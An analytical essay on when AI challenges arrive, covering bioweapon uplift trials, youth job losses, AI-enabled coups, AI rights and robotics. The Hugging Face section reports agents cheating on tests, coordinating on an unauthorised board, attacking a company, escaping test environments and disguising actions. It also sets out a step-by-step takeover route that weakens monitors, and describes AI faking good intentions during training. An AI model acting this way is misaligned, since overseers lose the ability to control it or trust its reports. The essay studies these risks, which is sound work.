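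The trial made some things easier than they would be for a terrorist. The models had no filters against dangerous requests, and participants had a fully equipped laboratory with all the materials they needed. They also never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But a real group could spend much longer than eight weeks and include someone with training. Hong and colleagues point out that trained researchers can spot AI's mistakes and ask it better questions, so AI may help experts before it helps novices.

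The models are also out of date, as the newest came out in August 2025, during the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, cites a finding that current models can accurately guide a user through making a live, dangerous virus. A user with accurate guidance could still fail in the laboratory, but inaccurate guidance was one of the obstacles in 2025.

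Nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The newest trial, in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), tested written plans rather than laboratory work. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's own Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Reviewers checked the plans for 14 things that a successful one would need. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but the sample was small and one participant's result was very different from the rest. The trial was also designed to compare the two models, so it is weak evidence that neither of them helps. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

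### Precautions came early

AI companies acted before they had laboratory evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for helping people with a basic scientific or technical background develop such weapons (*System card*, 2025). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in a press report copied on Longterm Wiki that the company's modelling suggested such a person "might" be able to make something like COVID. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as its first model with "High" capability in biology, also as a precaution.

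In 2026, Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The distinction is sensible because making a known weapon mostly requires existing knowledge and laboratory skill, while making a new one also requires research.

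Anthropic has consistently judged that its best models reach CB-1 but not CB-2, though it sounds less sure than it used to. In June, it called the judgement on CB-2 "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 also reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2, but said it held this view "with some uncertainty".

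The wording of CB-2 changed during the year, which makes the judgements harder to compare. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older version covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer one requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new standard seems harder to meet, because a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them.

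Testing is another weak point. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 from outside the company, noted that Anthropic's conclusion depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. If each new model requires weeks of work by scarce specialists, companies will be tempted to test less thoroughly as they release models faster.

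### Which came first?

The two fields come in a different order depending on the stage of arrival.

| Stage | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| A developer takes precautions against serious misuse | May 2025 (Anthropic), July 2025 (OpenAI) | February 2026 (OpenAI) |
| A developer declares its highest risk level | None announced | September 2026 (OpenAI) |
| AI completes a whole attack, or provides clear uplift in making a weapon, in a realistic test | Not shown (no significant uplift in the trial of summer 2025) | April 2026 (simulated company network) |
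| Attackers use AI against real targets | None publicly known | November 2025 (Anthropic's report) |

Biology came first only in the top row. The most obvious explanation is that companies are more cautious about biology than about cyber attacks. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, which is far worse than a stolen database, so a company might reasonably add safeguards when it thinks there is a 5% chance that its model could help a terrorist start one.

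Another explanation is that laboratory skill is harder to test than biological knowledge. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result was worrying, but companies had no quick way to find out whether it mattered in practice. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions and published their results six months after the last one, when much better models were already available. By contrast, testers can run a simulated cyber attack in hours or days and repeat it whenever a new model comes out.

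The dates in the top row therefore reflect fear and uncertainty more than what AI could do. In the other rows, which require someone to show that AI works or use it on a real target, cyber comes first.

Companies' release decisions also fit this order. Anthropic released Opus 4 to the public with new biological safeguards. A year later, it delayed wide access to Mythos by four months because of the risk of cyber attacks, according to the Russian article *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026).

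The evidence for Alexander's prediction about fear is more mixed. AI companies worried about biology before hacking, but most governments seem to have feared hacking first. By October 2026, the British government was paying for protection against both. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for new cyber defences.

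The bottom row may also be less clear-cut than it looks. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Experts quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* disagreed about how serious the five cases were. Marc Eloit, a virologist, saw nothing in them that people couldn't have done without AI, though he thought AI made the methods accessible to more people. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence, said it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme.

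Wain-Hobson replies that all five users had tried to hide who they were and get around Claude's safeguards, which is odd for someone doing ordinary research. I find this suspicious, but a scientist might also hide legitimate work because the filters keep blocking it. Either way, the users had scientific training, so we would have learned little from trials with novices about how much AI could help them.

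There is even less sign of AI pursuing biological weapons by itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published in October, finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or released a pathogen.

### The virus doesn't need a factory

Biological weapons may arrive later than cyber attacks and still leave less time to respond because, as Chan and colleagues point out, viruses spread by themselves, unlike vaccines.

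Suppose that a new virus has infected 100 people in a country of 60 million by the time doctors notice it, and that the total doubles every week. It would reach the whole population in about 19 weeks. (A real epidemic would slow down before then, as people stayed at home or became immune.) If a vaccine takes 10 weeks to design and another 30 to test, manufacture and distribute, it is ready after 40 weeks. If AI cuts the design time to one week, the vaccine is ready after 31 weeks, still 12 weeks too late, because the steps after design take 30 weeks on their own.

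AI could cut some of those 30 weeks too, for example by planning better trials or finding faults in a production line. But many of the delays come from human bodies, factories and official procedures. Attackers can also choose which virus to release and when, while defenders don't know which vaccine they need until people fall ill.

### Protection that doesn't need to know the virus

Societies don't have to wait for a vaccine. They can prepare other defences in advance, some of which work against almost any airborne virus. Good masks and respirators filter out particles even if the virus is new. Filters and ultraviolet lamps can also clean the air in schools, hospitals and offices.

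If masks and cleaner air slowed the virus in the example above so that infections doubled every two weeks instead of every week, it would take about 38 weeks to reach everyone. The ordinary vaccine would still come too late, at 40 weeks. But the vaccine that AI helped to design would arrive at 31 weeks, when about 4.6 million people, or 8% of the population, had been infected. AI's nine-week saving could therefore protect most of the country, though it would help little without masks and cleaner air.

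These defences are physical, so they have the same problem as vaccines if people start too late. A factory can't make 60 million respirators in a week, and installing air filters in every school might take years. But the work doesn't depend on knowing which virus will be used, so most of it can happen before an attack.

Other defences aim to stop anyone from making a weapon. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. This works only if nearly all suppliers do it, since an attacker needs to find just one that doesn't. The checks also have to keep improving. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions tests in which AI agents were better than the typical expert at getting past them.

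Safeguards in AI models can also be ready before the models are released, but they are far from reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used models from 2025, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Filters may have improved since then, but they can't protect an open-weight model once someone removes them. Chan and colleagues worry that models that can help with biological weapons could arrive before sufficient safeguards do.

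None of these measures is enough alone. According to Hindustan Times, RAND recommends combining limits on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. An attacker who gets past a model's filters might still fail to buy the DNA, and one who obtains the DNA might still lack the skill to use it. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that lack of skill was still a large obstacle in 2025, but AI could weaken this obstacle, so relying on it for long would be risky.

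Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), has up to £300 million in public money and company commitments. Its first two aims are to detect new threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. In the example, if infections double every week, noticing the virus at about 6 infections instead of 100 would give vaccine makers four more weeks. Even the AI-designed vaccine would still be about eight weeks late, so the lab's work will be much more valuable if the country also has enough respirators and clean air to slow the virus.

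## Where do job losses, power grabs, loss of control and AI rights fit?

Job losses, power grabs, loss of control and disputes over AI rights need little new physical technology. For example, an office can replace a trainee with software it already pays for, whereas a biological weapon requires a laboratory. The timing of these challenges depends more on how quickly organisations adopt AI, what institutions allow and how AI systems behave than on new inventions.

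This makes their timing harder to estimate than a weapon's, but job losses and loss of control may have begun. AI may already be reducing the number of entry-level office jobs for young people, and hundreds of AI agents have attacked a real company without anyone telling them to.

### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, by how much of the work a language model could do.

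They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

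Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they have. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees usually hires 100 graduates a year and now hires 80. Nobody loses a job, and after a year the firm is only 2% smaller than it would have been, but it has hired 20% fewer graduates. Total employment could therefore look healthy for years while first jobs become scarce.

There are good reasons to suspect that AI is causing the declines. They are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do their work. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that young workers have lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. AI is good at applying such knowledge,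 which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the sample excludes technology firms.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that each occupation requires, and some of it began before generative AI. It is also larger in their sample than in national surveys, and the sample contains too many large firms and exposed jobs to represent the whole economy.

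Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that it is a mistake to attribute an earlier version of these results to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in America and Britain, beginning in 2022. Their findings make the pattern more credible, but the timing weakens the case that AI caused it. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year, so any decline that began much earlier must have had another cause, at least at first.

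Workers already use AI at scale. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that close to half of American workers have adopted it. Mass job loss has not arrived, but if AI caused the gap among young workers, its effect was already measurable in the summer of 2025, a few months before Anthropic's report on the hackers who used Claude. In that case, job losses would be one of the first challenges to begin, though one of the slower ones to grow.

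Better AI doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs, even in the occupations it changes most. If AI halves the work needed to write a program and customers order three times as many programs, software companies need 50% more programmers. If customers order only 20% more, the companies need 40% fewer. Many manual jobs can't disappear until robots are good enough to do them. We should therefore expect losses to start in some kinds of office work and to reach the whole economy much later, if at all.

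### Three ways to seize power with AI

Replacing people with AI could also remove a check on rulers. Even dictators depend on soldiers, police and administrators, who can desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a ruler would no longer need these supporters if AI did their jobs and always obeyed.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which a small group could use AI to take over a country.

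| Route | Who might try it | What it requires of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty: AI replaces officials, soldiers or police and obeys one leader | A head of state or a general | It can do these jobs with little human help, which for soldiers and police includes controlling robots |
| Secret loyalty: AI seems to work normally but has hidden instructions to serve someone else | The head of an AI company, or an insider | It can pass security tests without revealing the instructions, and important institutions rely on it |
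| Exclusive access: a small group has AI that nobody else can match | Senior people in an AI company or a government | It far exceeds what opponents have in hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design |

AI that is openly loyal to a leader could help with a power grab even before there are robot soldiers. Suppose a president wants to stay in office after losing an election. She needs officials to invent reasons for annulling the result and prosecutors to charge her opponents. If 5,000 people have to take part, somebody will probably refuse or tell a journalist. But if AI can do most of the work, she may need only 50 people she trusts.

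AI could help an elected leader misuse the bureaucracy fairly early, but she would still need somebody to control crowds of protesters. Robots that could do this are likely to come late, and human soldiers might refuse, so a human army could still stop her.

Slow adoption of AI in government also delays any coup that relies on AI officials. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models. They want governments to fix this so that officials get better advice, but faster adoption would also shorten the delay.

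The danger from secretly loyal AI also depends on adoption. Hidden instructions could decide a coup if they are in software that directs an air force, but they are of little use to a plotter in a system that only answers questions about parking permits. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a foreign enemy could insert such instructions by hacking, and would then control the weapons instead of just disabling them.

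Exclusive access to the strongest models depends least on adoption by governments, so it might become dangerous first. AI companies already use their strongest models internally for months before release. At the current pace of AI progress, a few months' lead is probably far too little to overpower a government, but it could be a much larger advantage during an intelligence explosion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies that grow along the same accelerating path, e^(t²), where t is time. One is always one unit of time ahead, so it is e^(2t+1) times as large as the other. This ratio keeps growing, from about 20 at t = 1 to about 150 at t = 2.

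This kind of power grab only works if the leader can keep its lead. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military advantage into a decisive one, but also that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. If opponents can use models only slightly worse than the leader's, they may be able to expose a plot or protect their computers. AI that mainly strengthens defence could make countries more secure.

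### Would people take over before AI does?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human takeover to become a risk first because AI can bring about a takeover more easily by helping willing people who already have a lot of power.

Suppose that controlling a country takes the cooperation of 1,000 officials and officers. A president who already has the support of 700 needs AI to replace or win over only the other 300. An AI that tries to take over by itself starts with no supporters, so it would have to be much more capable. The president's power grab should therefore become possible first.

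But the first kind of takeover to become possible may not be the first to happen. A coup needs someone prepared to risk prison or death, and AI that will help. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that developers could train AI to refuse requests to help someone seize power. By contrast, an AI with goals of its own might try to take over as soon as it thought it could succeed.

If human takeover becomes possible two years before AI takeover, and each year there is a 2% chance that somebody succeeds, there is a 96% chance that no human will have taken over by the time AI can do so alone. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that even a long head start might not matter much if few people try.

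An AI could also gain power through a human. An AI that wanted to control a country might offer to help an ambitious president and so gain the support of her 700 supporters. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* at the online forum LessWrong argues that anyone who attempts a coup with an AI's help has to trust the AI and can't easily have other people control it at the same time. That could make it very easy for the AI to keep the power for itself.

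The same commenter says that if the AI handed over power as instructed, this would be some evidence that it was safe. The evidence would be weak, because an AI might obey for now and wait for a better opportunity. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI could fake good intentions during training, and the same strategy could work after a coup. It might be years before anyone knew whether the new president or her AI was really in charge.

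The argument from existing power is therefore a good reason to expect that AI will be able to help with a coup before it can carry one out alone, but a much weaker reason to think that the first successful takeover will leave a human in control.

### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents can get out of control long before they are able to take over a country. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests. It intended each agent to work alone, but the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

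The attack lasted about six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested only one or two agents were involved.

The larger numbers come from outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

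This makes the findings more trustworthy than a company's account of its own mistake. But six days is a short time to study more than a thousand agents, and the investigation covered only events from 7 to 13 July.

The agents had a much smaller aim than taking over OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) says they found a way to cheat on all the tests within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their answers.

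In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about this scorer. She had assumed they were trying to steal the answers. She was also surprised by how much the agents cooperated. Some risked failing their own tests so that others could learn something useful, and several ended their runs early as a result.

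An agent disguised one of its actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied. Most of these disguises seemed to be small trials and were fairly easy to spot, but Cotra can't rule out better ones that the investigators missed.

Loss of control usually means that AI acts outside what its operators intend and that the operators can't reliably stop it. The July incident clearly meets the first condition and partly meets the second, since the attack went on for days. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

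Smaller incidents are more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Faking a result is far less alarming than attacking a company, but this many cases suggest that the July incident did not result from a single unlucky cause.

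No publicly known coup has relied on AI, so limited loss of control seems to have come before any AI-enabled power grab. This comparison is a little unfair because it compares a small loss of control with the seizure of a whole country. Governments already use AI for video surveillance, which can help an authoritarian ruler find dissenters and stay in power. If we count small steps towards both outcomes, it is unclear which came first.

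### From a hack to a takeover

Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, when a single agent typically changed a test or looked at answers it wasn't supposed to see, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is comparing how agents behave, not estimating how likely a takeover is or how soon one might happen.

The route she describes has several more steps:

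1. Agents set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company.
2. They draw newer, more capable models into it and weaken the systems that monitor them.
3. The company hands over more and more work, until the agents control its operations and its future models.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on the same AI, which allows the agents to seize power by force.

Cotra thinks the best agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months of her post, or by about the end of February 2027. She gives no dates for the other steps, but finds it plausible that the first could lead to a takeover.

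The last two steps depend on people as well as AI. A company might check its agents' work more carefully after an incident, and an army might keep AI away from its most dangerous weapons. This kind of takeover could therefore happen only after much of the same AI adoption that a coup by AI officials would require. If governments depend on AI before they can control it, human and AI takeover might become possible at almost the same time.

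One reader of Cotra's post asks why OpenAI didn't run the tests on computers without internet access. That would be sensible for tests, but it is less practical for agents that do a company's everyday research, because they need access to its code and computers. Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

More capable agents may also be harder to catch. The agents in July were trying to fool a program and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra fears that future agents will hide better and that companies might play down the problem, so there may not be another warning as clear as this one. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research themselves, they could lose the expertise to notice problems. Faulty AI could then pass its goals on to the models it helps build.

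### A dispute that doesn't need a digital mind

AI rights could become a political issue whether or not any AI can feel anything. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. They told the experts to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly life can go for them.

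| By the end of | Median probability that a digital mind exists |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Most experts (89%) thought digital minds were unlikely to come before AGI (AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work). This is weaker evidence about the order than it seems. Caviola and Saad warn that many respondents may have expected AGI soon and been unsure about digital minds, without believing that one has to follow the other.

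The survey probably also included too many people who take digital minds seriously, since Caviola and Saad recruited partly from research groups on the subject. But they cite another survey in which AI researchers and the American public also gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050.

The first date in the table has passed, but nobody can say for certain whether the event happened. Testers can count how many steps an AI model completes when it attacks a simulated company, but they have no comparable test for subjective experience. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that we don't know the criteria for consciousness even in living things.

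Asking an AI whether it has feelings doesn't settle the question, because its developer influences the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two opposite commercial pressures. Companies have a reason to build AI that acts as if it had feelings, because customers may want companions and assistants that seem human. But they also have a reason to train AI to deny having feelings, or to say that it likes to serve, which could help them avoid awkward questions about how they treat it.

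The public dispute over AI rights can start before anyone knows whether AI systems feel anything. Many teenagers already use AI companions regularly. Some users will come to believe that their companion suffers when its maker changes or deletes it, while many other people will find the idea absurd. A court or parliament might then have to decide whether a company may switch off a companion that a million people love, long before scientists agree on an answer.

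Caviola and Saad told the experts to assume that the first digital mind would exist by 2040. Under that assumption, the experts expected deep disagreement, and they expected a large part of the public to believe in digital minds within ten years of their creation. These answers are little help in predicting how many people will believe in digital minds before any exist.

Most of the experts expected that, among AI systems without experiences, only a minority would consistently claim to have them. Even a small minority could be a lot of systems. If a billion copies of AI models were running and 1% made such claims, ten million would be asking for sympathy or legal protection.

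If digital minds arrive, the dispute could become much more important within a few years. The experts' median estimates suggest that within five years of the first digital mind, such minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans. A country could easily spend that long debating its first law on the subject. When their report came out in August 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan and only one leading AI company, Anthropic, that had publicly acknowledged the possibility.

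Some legal questions about AI will probably come up well before the question of rights. Courts have to decide who is liable when an AI agent damages a company's computers, for example, even if the agent isn't conscious. Protection from cruelty could follow, since the experts expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm within a decade of the first digital mind. They expected much less support for full civil rights.

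Voting rights for AIs would be especially difficult. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the obvious rule of one vote per copy would give most power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. In a country with 50 million voters, an AI that made 60 million copies of itself would have a majority.

The timing of AI rights could also affect the risk of losing control. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that more freedom might make an AI takeover easier, because AI would start with more power. But it might also give AI less reason to deceive people, since it could pursue its goals openly. A government that waits to grant rights until it can reliably control AI would avoid making a takeover easier, but the delay could do enormous harm if some AI can already suffer.

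## Why are robots, nanotechnology and space industry expected late?

The challenges that forecasters place last require a lot of construction. Robots can't transform industry until there are many millions of them, advanced nanotechnology needs tools that nobody has made, and industry in space needs both cheap rockets and capable robots.

### Robots that build robots

The idea of industry that reproduces itself is older than modern AI. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the subject, describes a factory that makes and assembles all its own parts. No factory can do this yet, because people still do the jobs between the machines, such as fitting cables, clearing jams and repairing whatever breaks. If robots could do those jobs, industry could expand without more workers.

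Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* argues that the case for a self-improving loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. AI software improves only through new ideas, which get harder to find, while industry can grow without them because twice as many robots and factories can make twice as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if the extra AI finds any improvements, output more than doubles. Growth would then keep speeding up until natural resources ran short.

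Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar proposed three stages for this growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). First, AI directs human workers, for example by telling a novice electrician what to do next. Then robots replace the workers, and industry can copy itself. Finally, industry builds with individual molecules.

The first stage could begin before good robots exist, but it soon reaches a limit. If AI guidance made every builder three times as productive, construction would triple once and then level off, because the number of builders wouldn't grow. Only the second stage allows growth to continue for many doublings.

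The doubling times from MacAskill and Moorhouse mentioned earlier range from days to years, and the one in *AI 2027* falls in between.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| The world economy today, for comparison | About 20 years |
| Automated factories that copy themselves | 2.5 years |
| The robot economy in *AI 2027*, if it had to manage without outside trade | About 1 year |
| Robots whose owners spend all the earnings on more robots | 6 months |
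| Fruit flies in ideal conditions | Under a week |

The six-month figure comes from a calculation by MacAskill and Moorhouse. A robot can work almost around the clock, about five times as many hours as an employee. If the employee earns $50,000 a year, the robot's work is worth $250,000. Electricity, computing and repairs cost perhaps $25,000 a year. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000 when MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, so a robot would pay for itself in a little over five months and earn a return of around 200% a year.

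The result depends on the robot being as good as the person it replaces. A robot that works at a fifth of human speed would earn $50,000 a year, or $25,000 after costs, and take four years to pay for itself. The return would also shrink as robots spread, because nobody would pay $50,000 a year for warehouse work if ten million robots were available to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that growth would slow once the market was full, though they think outside investors could speed it up before then.

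A single part that robots can't yet make can also slow the whole loop. Suppose a robot factory makes everything in a robot except the computer chips. It can double its output every six months only if the supply of chips doubles too, and a chip plant takes years to build. Until robots can make the chips as well, the loop can grow only as fast as its slowest essential supplier.

Raw materials would become a constraint later. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times the world's current energy use. With present technology, the panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times as much as geologists think is available in known and undiscovered deposits. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times more than that, but at much lower concentrations, so industry would also have to develop new mining methods or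 substitutes for copper.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Output of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a low level. According to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), the research firm Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 since the start of the year.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three totals for the first half of the year. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 and Counterpoint more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. But there is little doubt that shipments are rising, since Counterpoint's total was almost 300% higher than a year earlier.

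Most of the recent growth is in robots that guide visitors, greet customers and serve in shops, rather than work in manufacturing. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Unitree, the second largest, sells mainly to researchers, schools and people who want them for entertainment. Counterpoint says robots in factories and warehouses are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

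There are already some signs of that growth. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains*, reports that industrial use is increasing, and the Chinese company UBTech now expects to ship 5,000 of its factory robots this year. But experts quoted in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) warn that mass production does not by itself make robots commercially useful. Robots used for tasks such as pouring tea for tourists also don't help build more robots.

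Older industrial robots are strong and precise but adapt badly. SemiAnalysis' *robotics levels of autonomy* explains that engineers design a separate, closed-off cell for each one, so that nothing unexpected gets in its way. A large new car assembly line can cost $10 million to $60 million and take years to build. A robot that could cope with an ordinary workshop would make much of this work unnecessary.

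MacAskill and Moorhouse see control and cost as the two main barriers to general-purpose robots. In 2025, they compared the dexterity of these robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". Yet according to its manufacturer's advertisement, a surgical robot under human control can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside. This suggests that robot hands are already better than the software that moves them. If so, rapid progress in AI could remove the control barrier quite suddenly.

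The cost of robots would take longer to fall, because it falls mainly as companies make more of them. The price of solar panels has dropped by about 20% each time the total number ever installed doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in the total number ever made would reduce the price by about 97.5%, from $100,000 to $2,500. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, companies would by then be making a billion robots a year.

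Output of a billion humanoids a year is a long way off at the current pace. Chinese companies shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about 80% of all those shipped, so the world total was around 18,000. If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, three times as many. Output would have to triple every year for another nine years to reach a billion.

However, humanoids may not be the best robots to count. *Toward deep automation* argues that they are the wrong machines for advanced manufacturing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect strong demand for humanoids at first, because today's equipment is designed for people, but think industry will later do better with specialised robots and equipment designed for them.

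Robot makers are also based in different places from the leading AI companies. Chinese firms made over 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the race to industrial dominance, perhaps by saving and reinvesting more of its output or by ignoring environmental rules. If so, the industrial explosion could bring a second struggle for power some years after the first.

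### Could superintelligence convert the factories in a year?

*AI 2027* forecasts a much faster transition than current robot sales suggest. In one of the scenario's two endings, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and by mid-2028 America and China have set up special economic zones with few regulations. AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to direct human workers as they convert existing factories to make robots. The robots help build better factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

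The main historical argument is that countries have converted their industry quickly before. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how the American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run during the Second World War. Three years later, the factory was producing a bomber every hour. The project had almost unlimited money, full government support, talented managers and a company that already knew how to build and staff factories.

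A superintelligence might have all of these advantages too. Investors would be eager to fund it, and governments would fear falling behind their rivals. AI companies could buy the factories, since in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined. *AI 2027* therefore assumes that if ordinary officials could manage the change in three years, superintelligence could do it in about one.

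Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, is sceptical of this step, though he admits that his objection rests only on "vague heuristics". A more specific reason for doubt is that the robots in the scenario are far more advanced than any that exist, so somebody would have to build them, find their faults and improve them before mass production. Ford didn't have to invent the bomber, because another company had designed it and was already making it. Factory machines also take time to make and install, however good the plan is.

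Current output gives a sense of the gap. Makers shipped about 5,300 humanoids a month in the third quarter of 2026. To reach a million a month by the end of 2028, output would have to grow almost tenfold every year. If it merely tripled, it would get there in 2031. (The comparison is a little harsh, since the scenario counts robots of every kind.)

This disagreement affects how long society would have between superintelligence and mass robotics, but even *AI 2027* puts superintelligence first.

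A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong suggests bypassing factories at first. Small creatures similar to fruit flies could breed very quickly, then merge and transform into large "biorobots" that would build ordinary factories and mines. Nobody knows how to make such creatures, and learning how would probably take many slow experiments. Still, the first self-expanding industry might not look much like today's.

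### Building with molecules

Atomically precise manufacturing means guiding reactive molecules so that each one bonds in exactly the right place. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the goal as a 3D printer for almost any stable arrangement of atoms. It could make better computer chips, medicines that act only where the body needs them, and devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It could also make weapons, perhaps including kinds nobody has thought of.

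The engineer Eric Drexler made the case for nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and, with detailed calculations, in *Nanosystems* (1992). He started from the fact that every living cell already contains molecular machines called ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and join amino acids in the order they specify. Drexler then calculated that stiff parts a few billionths of a metre across could hold molecules steadily enough to control where they react, despite the constant jostling from heat. Machines made of such parts could build more machines like themselves.

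Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, raised two objections. The first was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and there isn't enough room around them for the "fat fingers" needed to control them all. The second was that the fingers would be "sticky", so an atom might bond to the tool and stay attached.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed picking up atoms one at a time. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes in the body do without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and can't make most of the materials modern technology relies on, such as steel or silicon crystals.

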